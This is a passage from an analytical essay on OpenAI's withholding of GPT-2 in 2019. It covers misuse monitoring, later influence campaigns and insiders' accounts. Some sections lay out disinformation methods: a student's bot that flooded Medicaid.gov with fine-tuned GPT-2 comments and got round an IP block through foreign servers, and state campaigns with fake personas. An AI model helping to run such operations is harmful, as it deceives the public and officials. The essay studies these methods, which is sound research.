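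The experiments were also not fully independent of OpenAI. Kreps paid for the Cornell research from her own research funds, but OpenAI provided early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement. Miles Brundage worked on both the study and the release, so he helped measure the danger and decide what to do about it. His involvement does not make the findings wrong, and the published result that GPT-2 left people's opinions unchanged did not make the model look more formidable.

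## What monitoring found after release

OpenAI watched for misuse between releases because surveys of readers showed how convincing GPT-2's text could be, but not whether anyone wanted to deceive people with it. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but almost no sign that they were attempting it.

### Where OpenAI looked

OpenAI did much of this work after deciding to withhold the model. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had been unsure in February how to characterise the risk of cheaper disinformation, and had since studied how disinformation campaigns work. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They also talked to security experts, activists who work on online abuse, companies that propagandists might target, and policymakers in defence and intelligence.

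Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers by skill and resources:

- Amateurs with few resources, who might have a political cause or just be curious.
- Programmers of moderate skill, who could build a malicious product such as a tool for filling websites with spam.
- "Advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled and well-funded groups, such as those that states sponsor, with long-term aims.

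Amateurs can cause trouble without writing any code. Twitter users once got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages by feeding it offensive phrases, and Microsoft had to take it down. Programmers had already built and shared tools that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord. Such tools have harmless uses, but malicious groups also organise on those sites. Solaiman and colleagues still judged the immediate risk to be minimal, because turning a tool into a working operation takes time.

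State-backed groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and they were also the hardest to observe. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering them and that governments and specialist companies were better placed to do so. That was sensible for a research laboratory, but it meant that OpenAI watched most closely the people least able to do serious harm.

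### Talk without code

OpenAI found people with little technical skill discussing misuse, but it found no direct misuse on public forums and no clear sharing of malicious code. These discussions had declined by mid-May.

The timing fits OpenAI's belief that media attention had prompted the discussion. Between February and mid-May, the public could download only the smallest GPT-2 model, so the discussion rose and fell without any change in the available technology. Some people may also have tried that model and lost interest. Either way, the amount of discussion was a poor measure of the danger. Outsiders could not check the decline because OpenAI did not name the forums or report how many posts it had found.

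When OpenAI released the full model in November, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had not seen anyone write code or documentation for these purposes. The accompanying report, however, mentioned "a small number of cases of explicit public plans for misuse". It gave no details, but OpenAI did not think the people behind the plans could carry them out.

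OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Solaiman and colleagues added that sophisticated criminals or states might be working with language models undetected, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar systems. They did not name the governments or explain the purpose of the experiments, which could have been to plan propaganda or to prepare to detect someone else's.

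Solaiman and colleagues also gave a technical reason why monitoring had found little misuse. It was still difficult to make a language model produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. They worried that someone would eventually offer an easy public service for generating text in bulk, similar to LOIC, a program that lets unskilled people take part in attacks that overload websites.

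### A test on a government website

In October 2019, Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard student, used GPT-2 to flood a government consultation with comments. American federal agencies have to consider public comments on many proposals, and they accept these comments through simple web forms. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Weiss fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 18,896 comments about earlier changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. He replaced the names of other states, cities and governors with names from Idaho, which was seeking permission to change its own programme.

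The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them, kept 1,001 and had a bot submit those to Medicaid.gov over four days. The site apparently blocked his computer after 897 comments, so the bot sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. The bot's comments made up 55% of the 1,810 the government received.

Weiss then asked 108 people to distinguish a sample of the bot's comments from comments submitted by humans. All of them had first passed a test with more obvious examples. They classified 49.6% of the comments correctly, no better than chance.

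Weiss submitted the comments as a demonstration. He put an identifying tag on each one, withdrew them all once the consultation had closed, and gave officials a list. He said in Harvard's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020) that he wanted federal agencies to understand how exposed they were. Eric Zelikman had warned of fake public comments when he defended OpenAI's decision, and Weiss showed that this fear was realistic. But the smallest model was good enough to write the comments, as it had been for the fake product reviews.

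The test also shows how much OpenAI's monitoring could miss. OpenAI's November statement, published six days after the bot's last comment, does not mention the episode. Watching extremist forums was unlikely to uncover a student working alone on an old laptop, and would not have uncovered a lobbyist doing the same thing in secret.

### Strange phrases in scientific papers

Two years later, researchers found what looked like malicious use. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) collected papers in which odd expressions had replaced standard scientific terms. "Artificial intelligence" had become "counterfeit consciousness", and "random forest", a common statistical method, had become "irregular timberland". Many of these papers appeared in one journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*.

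The researchers suspected language models, so they ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on 389 abstracts that the journal had accepted within 30 days of submission. The detector scores each text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be synthetic. They also ran it on several other groups of abstracts for comparison.

| Abstracts | Share scoring 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|
| Papers the journal accepted quickly | 81% |
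| Earlier papers in the same journal | 16% |
| Random sample from the same publisher, 2021 | 3% |
| Papers from respected mathematics journals | 0% |
| The same mathematics papers, translated into Chinese and back | 20% |
| Chinese papers, translated into English by software | 36% |

Something had clearly gone wrong at the journal, but the last two rows show why the detector could not establish that anyone had used GPT-2. Translation software alone could push a genuine abstract's score above 0.9. The 81% is well above what translation produced in these samples, but Spinbot was another possible explanation. This free website had been replacing words with synonyms for about a decade, and it turned the standard terms into the same odd phrases. One suspicious paper contained garbled versions of two other papers' abstracts. The originals scored below 1%, and the garbled versions scored 59% and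 97%.

Cabanac's *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) made the stronger claim that people were using recent advances in text generation to publish nonsensical articles. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) instead attributes tortured phrases to paraphrasing tools that people use to evade plagiarism checks. The second account fits the Spinbot evidence better. Some of the papers may still have contained text from GPT-2, but the evidence does not identify any.

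### What misuse of far stronger models looks like

The fears of 2019 are easier to judge now that propagandists have used much better models than GPT-2. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose operators used ChatGPT.

The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, led by an invented woman called Mia Clark, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), the group also released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the Bolivian government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government had to deny it. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen publications.

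OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. Their success did not come from mass-produced text. Local researchers recruited by the Russian campaign's think tank wrote much of what it published, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The people behind the Russian accounts used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

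The Iranian operators generated batches of social media comments, which is close to what OpenAI had feared in 2019, but few people responded. The articles in real publications probably had a better chance of being read, since one of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook.

These cases are not a representative sample of all misuse, because OpenAI can investigate only accounts on its own service. It gets no usage data from a propagandist who runs a downloaded model, just as it got none from people who downloaded GPT-2. OpenAI therefore has much better evidence about misuse in 2026 than about misuse in 2019, when it had to rely largely on what people said in public.

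### Five explanations for the quiet

OpenAI's failure to find misuse of GPT-2 has at least five possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The danger was overstated | Language models cause little damage even after much stronger ones become widely available |
| GPT-2 was too weak | People try to misuse GPT-2, give up, and succeed with later models |
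| The delay helped | Misuse rises soon after each larger release, or platforms can point to defences they built during the wait |
| Misuse went unseen | Leaked files, court cases or archived posts reveal campaigns that used GPT-2 |
| Cheaper methods were good enough | Propagandists already paid very little for text, and they keep hiring people after better models arrive |

The delay is the weakest explanation for the apparent lack of misuse, because it cannot explain why nobody seemed to misuse the smaller models that were already public. If withholding the full model had been preventing widespread abuse, that abuse should have started in late August, when the Brown students published their full-size copy. OpenAI had seen no sign of it by November. But ten or eleven weeks is not long to build an operation, so this does not quite rule out the delay as an explanation.

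GPT-2's weakness explains more, but not everything. Within months, legitimate users had built tools that completed lines of code, corrected grammar, wrote poetry and ran text games. In most of these uses, a person can ignore a bad suggestion or laugh at it, but a spammer who sends a million messages has nobody to check them. Still, Weiss's test shows that GPT-2 was good enough to write short, formulaic comments if someone was willing to discard half of them.

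Whether that was worth doing depends on the alternatives. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. Weiss cites an analysis that traced about 96% of them to simple search-and-replace software. One campaign built its sentences from interchangeable phrases. With eight slots and three options for each, a single sentence has

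$$3^8=6{,}561$$

versions, and nobody needs to read them all. Suppose Weiss spent 15 seconds on each comment he reviewed. He would have needed almost nine hours to get 1,001 usable ones. That is far less than writing them by hand, but far more than filling in a template. GPT-2's comments would have been harder to expose afterwards, but researchers exposed the 2017 fakes only after the consultation had closed, which may have been late enough for the people behind them.

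A language model can also be less useful when people will do the work for low wages. CyberScoop reports that the Russian operators of 2026 discussed pay scales and hiring for the think tank's staff, even though they had access to a model that writes far better than GPT-2. A person can also interview sources, build a reputation and answer an editor's phone call. Solaiman and colleagues noted that platforms catch abusers partly through internet addresses, timing and networks of accounts. Better text does not help an abuser hide these signals.

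The case that the danger was overstated is strong for GPT-2 but weaker for language models in general. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion. They can do some harm even if no voter changes sides, for example by forcing a government to deny a false rumour during a protest. In 2019 OpenAI worried about both GPT-2 and where the technology was heading, and its worry about the technology's direction was closer to the truth.

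### How much finding nothing can prove

Unseen misuse is the hardest explanation to test, because it predicts that monitoring will find nothing. Monitoring still provides some evidence, and the amount depends on how often it would catch misuse that was really happening. If $p$ is the probability of misuse before anyone looks, and $d$ is the probability that monitoring would detect it, then

$$P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

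Suppose an observer starts out thinking that misuse is as likely as not, and that monitoring would catch it 30% of the time. Finding nothing should then lower the observer's probability of misuse from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.7}{0.5\times 0.7+0.5}\approx 41\%$$

The drop is small because monitoring that misses 70% of cases will usually find nothing whether or not misuse is taking place.

OpenAI must have been much more likely to detect misuse by some groups than by others. If it would have noticed 80% of amateurs who boasted on forums, finding none lowers the probability of misuse by that group from 50% to 17%. If it would have noticed only 5% of state operations, finding none lowers the probability of misuse by states from 50% to 49%. These detection rates are guesses, but they show why OpenAI could reasonably become less worried about amateurs while learning almost nothing about state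 operations.

OpenAI's repeated searches for misuse added limited evidence because they kept covering the same sort of public forum. Someone who never posted there in March was unlikely to start in September. If three independent searches, each with a 30% chance of detecting misuse, had found nothing, they would have lowered the probability of misuse from 50% to 26%. OpenAI's searches were not independent, so they would have lowered it less.

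Researchers could still improve on this evidence by running a detector over archived posts from before and after February 2019. The older posts cannot contain text from GPT-2, so the share of them that the detector flags is its false positive rate. A higher share afterwards would suggest that people had used GPT-2 or something like it. The researchers would then have to rule out translation and rewriting software as the cause, which was a major problem in the study of scientific papers.

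### Why a harmless outcome does not settle the argument

If an analyst in February 2019 had correctly given the full model a 10% chance of causing serious harm, withholding it would still have looked unnecessary in hindsight nine times out of ten. The decision could still have been reasonable, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that never burns down.

A small risk does not justify every precaution, however. Withholding a model is worthwhile if

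$$p\times r\times H>C$$

where $p$ is the probability of serious harm, $r$ is the share of that harm a delay would prevent, $H$ is the size of the harm and $C$ is the cost of waiting. With a 10% risk and a delay that would prevent a quarter of the harm, the harm would have to be more than 40 times as large as the cost. OpenAI's critics could therefore accept its estimate of the risk and still reject its decision, for example because they thought the delay would prevent almost nothing.

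The outcome counts against anyone who had been confident of disaster. If one forecaster had put the chance of serious, visible harm at 80% and another at 10%, a year without such harm would have been 4.5 times as likely under the second forecast (90%) as under the first (20%). OpenAI had said only that it was unsure, which is compatible with either outcome.

The outcome is even weaker evidence about OpenAI's sincerity. It counts slightly against it, because a laboratory that privately knew its model was harmless would have had more reason to fake concern. If models withheld by sincere laboratories turned out harmless 85% of the time, and those withheld by insincere ones 95% of the time, a harmless outcome would lower the probability of sincerity from 50% to 47%.

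OpenAI's reaction to finding so little misuse is also ambiguous. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the threats from less skilled abusers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". People who had really been worried would write that after months of monitoring. But OpenAI released the full model the day the report came out, and it needed a reason to consider the release safe.

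## What participants said afterwards

The harmless outcome did little to show whether OpenAI had been sincere. The people who made the decision are better placed to know, and several have since described it, some after leaving OpenAI for a competitor. They disagree about whether the caution was wise and about the reasons for it, but none of them says that OpenAI invented its worry. Neither does a journalist who has become one of the company's harshest critics.

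### Hao's account of an internal fight

Karen Hao published a long, unflattering article about OpenAI in MIT Technology Review in February 2020, after three days at its office. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), she found a gap between what the company stood for in public and how it worked in private. Hao reported that OpenAI denied having staged a stunt with GPT-2. Its staff had debated the decision internally and wanted to set a precedent for handling riskier research.

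The denial is weak evidence, because OpenAI would have made it whether or not it was true. The debate is more interesting, and a senior OpenAI employee described it in an anonymous 2020 interview with an academic. Staff had played with GPT-2 throughout 2018 as it improved, and the employee remembered people saying that OpenAI should not release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, the employee generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit while sitting in an airport. The employee posted samples on the company's internal chat, noting how many attempts each had taken, and colleagues became more alarmed.

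A private message from January 2019 in which staff worried about fake news would be strong evidence of sincerity. This account comes close, but it is a recollection of such messages by an employee who supported the decision. That employee may also be one of the people who have spoken publicly under their own names, so the account can't safely be counted as coming from an additional witness.

The same employee said the decision was partly symbolic. Progress was fast, the employee argued, and if researchers did not start changing their publication norms while the idea still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. The team expected a miserable reception. This is weak evidence that OpenAI was not after admiration, though ridicule also brings publicity.

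Hao returned to the subject in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 260 people who worked at OpenAI or were close to it. She told Big Think later that year that she had come to see the GPT-2 episode as the first clash between the company's "doomers", who fear that AI could kill everyone, and its "boomers", who expect it to make everyone rich and happy. In her account, the doomers led the effort to withhold GPT-2. They wanted to develop the technology quickly but release nothing, so that they would have time to make it safe. The boomers resented the mockery because they had never thought the model needed withholding.

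Hao is a harsh critic of OpenAI. She compares it to a colonial empire and says its founders wanted to dominate AI from the start. She once assumed that talk of doom was only rhetoric to help companies consolidate power, but changed her mind after meeting people whose voices trembled as they described it. Her criticism of OpenAI and her earlier skepticism make her account unusually good evidence that the fear was real. A reporter this critical, with this many sources, might attribute the decision to real fear 80% of the time if that was the cause, and 25% of the time if it was a stunt, since somebody would probably have told her about a stunt. These percentages are guesses, but they give a likelihood ratio of 3.2, which would take a reader from even odds of sincerity to 76%. Few other pieces of evidence about motive deserve a ratio that high.

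Some details of her reconstruction fit the record less well. She says both camps softened partly because an open-source GPT-2 appeared and nothing terrible followed. But the Brown students published their copy two days after OpenAI announced plans to release the full model within months. If one camp wanted to release nothing, it had already been overruled in February, when OpenAI published the smallest model on the first day. And in its 2019 statements, OpenAI warned about spam, impersonation and fake news, not extinction. Hao's book opens with the struggle over Sam Altman's removal as chief executive in November 2023, and she may be projecting that later split onto a quieter disagreement.

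OpenAI has not helped settle the matter. Hao says the company never responded to her book, although Altman publicly recommended two other books he had participated in.

### Clark on what the team got wrong

The fullest account from a named participant is by Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and was at Anthropic when he published it. In *Import AI 375* (2024), a special edition of his newsletter, he compared the February 2019 warnings with what had happened since.

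He wrote that every misuse on the list had occurred, but mostly with much better models and much later than the team expected. The effects had also been less significant so far. The most disruptive use was probably one that OpenAI had not listed. People were filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, not out of malice.

Clark thought the team had gone wrong partly by asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2. Few organisations, even counting intelligence agencies, had as much skill and money as OpenAI. Misuse became common only once the tools were very easy to use, and he gave ChatGPT and Anthropic's own Claude.ai as examples. He is a little hard on himself, because he and his colleagues had warned in their 2019 report that someone might offer the public a simple service for generating text in bulk, though they did not predict that OpenAI would be the one to do it.

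He also conceded that, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation had pointed out at the time, OpenAI had no experiment to support its warning that people would use the technology to impersonate others. The later comparison of synthetic and real news articles had been much more helpful.

Another of Clark's admissions is more doubtful. He suspects that the slow release backfired because researchers built their own versions to prove OpenAI wrong, and that simply publishing the model would have led to fewer replications. Connor Leahy's project supports this, since the mystique around GPT-2 was part of what attracted him. But fewer replications would not have meant less access, because if OpenAI had published the weights in February, nobody would have needed a replication to misuse the model. The backlash matters more if it led additional groups to learn how to train large models, though some of them,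 such as NVIDIA, had commercial reasons to learn anyway.

Clark's last lesson was about cost. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost $50,000 to train in 2019, calculated that the same job cost about $250 in 2024, and doubled both figures to be careful. On these numbers the price fell 200-fold in five years. If it fell at a steady rate, the time it took to halve was

$$\frac{60\ \text{months}}{\log_2 200}\approx 7.8\ \text{months}$$

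so the price of a copy would have dropped by slightly more than half during the nine months in which OpenAI withheld the full model. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes so much cheaper so quickly. This is convincing for any fixed level of ability. It is less convincing for the most advanced models of the day, because developers keep spending more on each new generation, and few others can afford to match them.

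He concluded that a risk can be real and still arrive later and do less damage than the people who foresaw it expect. This is a serious problem for AI policy, he thought, when those people use their forecast to justify restrictions now. He preferred a few measures that would be useful in any future to an elaborate plan for a particular one. He had become wary of licences for AI developers, limits on openly released models and a worldwide pause, because governments rarely give back powers. The only February 2019 recommendation he still held with confidence was that governments should monitor AI's capabilities and effects.

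The GPT-2 case alone can't support all of that. The forecasters were early this time, but they could be late next time. Clark's worry about governments keeping power is based on the history of regulation, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-2 voluntarily and reversed the decision within a year. He also acknowledged that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected.

Clark has several interests that could affect his account. A company like Anthropic benefits if people remember the withholding of GPT-2 as responsible. Clark's essay is more critical of the decision than that interest would suggest, though any AI developer might welcome its argument against licences. He remembers having had "a greater level of naive earnestness", but someone who had taken part in a publicity stunt would also much rather confess to naivety than to cynicism.

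### OpenAI's new explanation and Brundage's reply

In early 2025, OpenAI reinterpreted the episode in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to practise for AGI is to treat today's weak systems as if they were far more powerful, and OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

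Copies of the passage differ. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version, probably an earlier one, in which OpenAI described "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" and said that it "didn't release" GPT-2. The version on OpenAI's site in mid-2026 has "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" and "initially didn't release". The change from "disproportionate" to "outsized" barely affects the meaning, but adding "initially" corrects an error, since a reader of the other version could conclude that OpenAI had never released GPT-2.

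Miles Brundage, who had helped devise the release strategy and later headed OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly after leaving the company. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage asked what part of the decision had depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI, and answered, "None of it." He said the release foreshadowed iterative deployment and was "100% consistent" with it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution.

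The older evidence mostly supports Brundage about the leap. In its February 2019 post, OpenAI cited misuse and the need for publication norms, and neither reason depends on AGI arriving suddenly. The employee interviewed in 2020 expected fast progress over several years and wanted the norms to be ready in time. Clark, writing before this dispute began, recalled that the team had looked at GPT-2 and foreseen the successors that anyone could build by scaling it up. He described "jumps in capability", but as part of a trend the team could already see.

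OpenAI's account is partly true, however. Its staff did regard GPT-2 as practice for more dangerous models, and OpenAI called the staged release a test case at the time. OpenAI's mistake in 2025 was to suggest that practice makes sense only if AGI will arrive suddenly, when it is also useful if AGI arrives gradually. Brundage can speak with authority about his own reasons and the discussions he joined, but not about what every colleague privately feared. If Hao is right about the doomers, some of them may have held the belief that OpenAI now attributes to the whole company.

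"100% consistent" is also too strong, because OpenAI did not announce the stages until May. OpenAI's iterative deployment of ChatGPT also lets the company see how people use a model and change or withdraw it. It could not do this with GPT-2 once the weights were published.

Mowshowitz, who was not involved in 2019, defended the decision on grounds that Brundage would reject. He called GPT-2 a "phase change" in what AI could do, and thought OpenAI was right to hold back the full model while nobody understood its effects. He wrote that the concerns look silly only in hindsight. He also argued that iterative deployment is a good policy only if a developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI did not set a stopping point for GPT-2 or mention one when it reinterpreted the episode six years later.

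The argument over history mattered because of what OpenAI might do next. Brundage thought OpenAI was treating concerns as alarmist in the post and requiring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted on them. He had argued about the same burden of proof with Anima Anandkumar on the TWIML panel in 2019, when OpenAI shared his position. By 2025 it had moved towards hers. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be preparing justifications for conduct that might not meet its earlier safety standards.

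OpenAI sells access to its models, so it benefits from the principle that releasing them aids safety. It could also easily criticise its caution of 2019, since Clark, Amodei and Brundage had all left. Neither fact makes the principle wrong, and watching how people use a model did teach OpenAI things its staff had not imagined, as Clark's essay shows.

Gary Marcus told Nolan that the post felt like marketing and was "a way to hype AGI". In 2026 he also treated the withholding of a model as hype. Both charges may be correct, but if withholding models and defending their release are equally good publicity, the publicity value of withholding GPT-2 is very weak evidence of why OpenAI did it.

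OpenAI has since used the term iterative deployment more broadly. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing internal access to a model that had behaved unexpectedly, building new tests and safeguards, and then restoring limited access. OpenAI said the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. If the term covers holding a model back while studying it, Brundage's description of GPT-2 is easier to accept.

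### Amodei, Musk and the trial

Dario Amodei helped create GPT-2, but his later statements are weak evidence of what he thought about withholding it in February 2019. According to Fortune (2023), he left to found Anthropic because he wanted to build a more trusted model, which is a criticism of what OpenAI became rather than a comment on GPT-2. NDTV reported that in 2026 he said Anthropic had held back an early version of Claude in 2022 for fear of starting an arms race. That later restraint makes it more believable that he favoured restraint at OpenAI. But by 2026 he was running a company that benefits from a reputation for caution, and the fear of an arms race is different from the fear of fake news that GPT-2 raised.

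Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, responded to Hao's article in 2020 by writing that his confidence in Amodei "for safety is not high" (quoted in Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism*). Musk had stepped down from OpenAI in 2018, the year before the announcement, so he could not describe the decision as an insider.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in California in spring 2026 and made internal memos, emails and text messages public. In *I Saw Up Close The Dark Reality Of OpenAI’s Race To Create God* (2026), an interview published after the trial, Hao said it was good to see much of what she had discovered laid out. Documents like these are more reliable than anyone's memory because they were written before people knew how things would turn out. But Hao was talking about the company's history in general, and being vindicated about how the founders behaved does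 not necessarily confirm her account of GPT-2.

### Where critics and defenders agree

Hao, Clark, Brundage and OpenAI's present management have little reason to protect one another, yet all describe a company where people worried about what AI could do, and none offers publicity as the real reason for withholding GPT-2. They also agree that the decision was about more than GPT-2. Their accounts are not fully independent, because Clark and Brundage worked together and Hao relied on people from the same company. Their agreement is still stronger evidence than the agreement among OpenAI's own 2019 statements, because everyone who signed those worked for OpenAI and had its decision to defend.

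The agreement covers less than OpenAI's defenders might like, because someone can be deeply worried about AI and only slightly worried about GPT-2. Wanting to set a precedent would have given OpenAI a reason to withhold the model even if its staff thought it was fairly safe. The employee who expected people to treat the change as a joke evidently knew that the case for withholding GPT-2 was not overwhelming.

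Memories may also be unreliable, because people who know how a story ended tend to recall having expected it. Participants may remember less fear than they felt, since GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, and more foresight than they had, since ChatGPT followed. GPT-2's successors were already famous when Clark wrote that he had seen them coming. The GPT-2 paper gives his account some support, because it reported that results improved with model size. The employee interviewed in 2020 is less likely to have overstated their foresight, because the interview took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

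The most valuable witnesses would be the people inside OpenAI who opposed withholding the model, because they would have had good reason to remember colleagues justifying the decision as a way to get headlines, and little reason to keep it quiet. Hao describes their resentment at being mocked for a precaution they had not wanted, but she does not describe them as accusing their colleagues of faking the concern behind it.

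## What withholding cost OpenAI and what it gained

Withholding GPT-2 lost OpenAI some goodwill and took up staff time, which were its main sacrifices. It gave up no sales, because it had nothing to sell, and it gained attention just as it was preparing to raise a great deal of money. These losses and gains let outsiders check some of what OpenAI's supporters often say, which is that it acted against its own interest. That claim goes further than saying that the people who withheld the model were worried, which may well be true.

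### When restraint reveals a motive

Suppose a developer can either withhold a model or release it. Let $B$ be the private benefit of withholding, such as publicity, and $C$ the private cost, such as angry colleagues or lost sales. Let $V$ be the value that a concerned developer places on the harm it expects to avoid. A developer that doesn't care about harm withholds the model if

$$B-C>0$$

and a concerned one withholds it if

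$$B-C+V>0$$

The numbers below are purely illustrative, with $B=3$ and $V=4$ throughout.

| Private cost $C$ | Unconcerned developer ($B-C$) | Concerned developer ($B-C+V$) | Who withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | Both |
| 5 | −2 | 2 | Only the concerned one |
| 8 | −5 | −1 | Neither |

At a cost of 2, both developers withhold, so observers can't tell them apart. At a cost of 5, only the concerned developer withholds, so observers can tell which one it is. At a cost of 8, even the concerned developer releases its model, so a release doesn't prove indifference. In general, withholding distinguishes the two only if $B<C<B+V$.

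Outsiders rarely know the cost. Suppose an observer thinks that $C$ could be anything from 0 to 10 with equal probability, while the developer knows the true figure. An unconcerned developer then withholds 30% of the time (when $C$ is below 3) and a concerned one 70% of the time (when $C$ is below 7). The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{B+V}{B}=\frac{7}{3}\approx 2.3$$

which would take the observer from even odds of concern to 70%. If publicity doubles $B$ to 6, the ratio falls to about 1.7 and the probability to about 63%. So whatever OpenAI gained by withholding GPT-2 makes the act weaker evidence of concern, even if nobody there was after the gain.

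Policy researchers often define costly signals differently, as promises that would harm the sender if broken. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes this harm as political, reputational or financial. Withholding GPT-2 barely meets that definition, because OpenAI had promised in February only to discuss its strategy again, and many of its critics wanted it to back down.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States could reassure its adversaries, also considers "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make the feared conduct difficult or impossible afterwards. Withholding a model does not foreclose anything, since OpenAI kept the weights and could still publish, license or sell GPT-2 later. Publishing the weights would have ended any hope of selling the model exclusively.

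### What OpenAI paid

The best-documented harm to OpenAI was hostility from other researchers. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a 2019 forum post, reported that most responses in the news and on Twitter called the decision a publicity stunt. It also warned that the news and Twitter favor angry reactions, so the hostility was probably less common among researchers than the number of complaints suggests.

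Researchers have practical as well as moral reasons to be open. Shevlane explains that the field expects them to publish their software promptly, and that once a paper is out, they can demand only a citation in return. A laboratory that withholds a model gives others less to build on and perhaps less reason to cite its work. But OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper and the smallest model on the first day, so any loss of citations is conjecture.

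The charge that it had betrayed openness hurt OpenAI more than it would have hurt most companies, because OpenAI had begun as a non-profit committed to sharing its research, code and patents. It is hard to say how much GPT-2 contributed to the damage. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of the criticism that followed Karen Hao's 2020 article, lists the accusation that OpenAI overdramatised GPT-2 alongside complaints about its for-profit arm, its deal with Microsoft and its growing secrecy. The for-profit arm alone caused an uproar. Irpan wrote *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* the day after OpenAI announced the new arm, but did not share the post widely at the time because "lots of people were yelling" (Irpan, 2020). OpenAI would have faced much of this anger even if it had released GPT-2 in full.

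Withholding GPT-2 also took staff time, though OpenAI never said how much. Eight of its roughly 100 employees signed the May update on GPT-2. Staff negotiated agreements with partners, watched forums, built a detector and wrote a long report. They might have done some of this work anyway, since policy was one of the three areas OpenAI organised its staff into.

In a later comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) wrote that many AI companies publish weights partly to strengthen their brand, help recruiting and attract outside developers to build on their technology. Withholding the full GPT-2 delayed these benefits for OpenAI by nine months, though it still got some of them from the smaller models.

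### No product to give up

Withholding GPT-2 did not cost OpenAI any product revenue, because it had no GPT-2 product to sell. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it could build the most value by working on new technology, "not commercial products". In July, OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but said that building one "would mean changing our focus". It made that change within eleven months, launching a service in June 2020 that OpenAI (2020) described that September as its "first commercial product".

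OpenAI might have licensed GPT-2 to another company, but releasing the weights for free would have made a licence almost worthless, so withholding them would have protected that revenue. A developer that withholds a model customers would pay for, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, has a much better claim to be acting against its commercial interest.

### From non-profit to paid access

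OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in the middle of its transformation from a charity into a business.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | Microsoft executives discuss OpenAI's plan for a commercial arm |
| Later in 2018 | OpenAI is raising $500 million through a new "capped-profit" structure |
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the capped-profit company |
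| 22 July 2019 | Microsoft and OpenAI announce a $1 billion investment |
| 5 November 2019 | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens access to GPT-3 through a commercial service |
| 22 September 2020 | OpenAI announces that it has licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft |

The capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, let investors and employees earn a limited return, and anything above the limit went to the non-profit that controlled it. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in an email to colleagues that such a cap was neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire, a technology news site, found the email among the court filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

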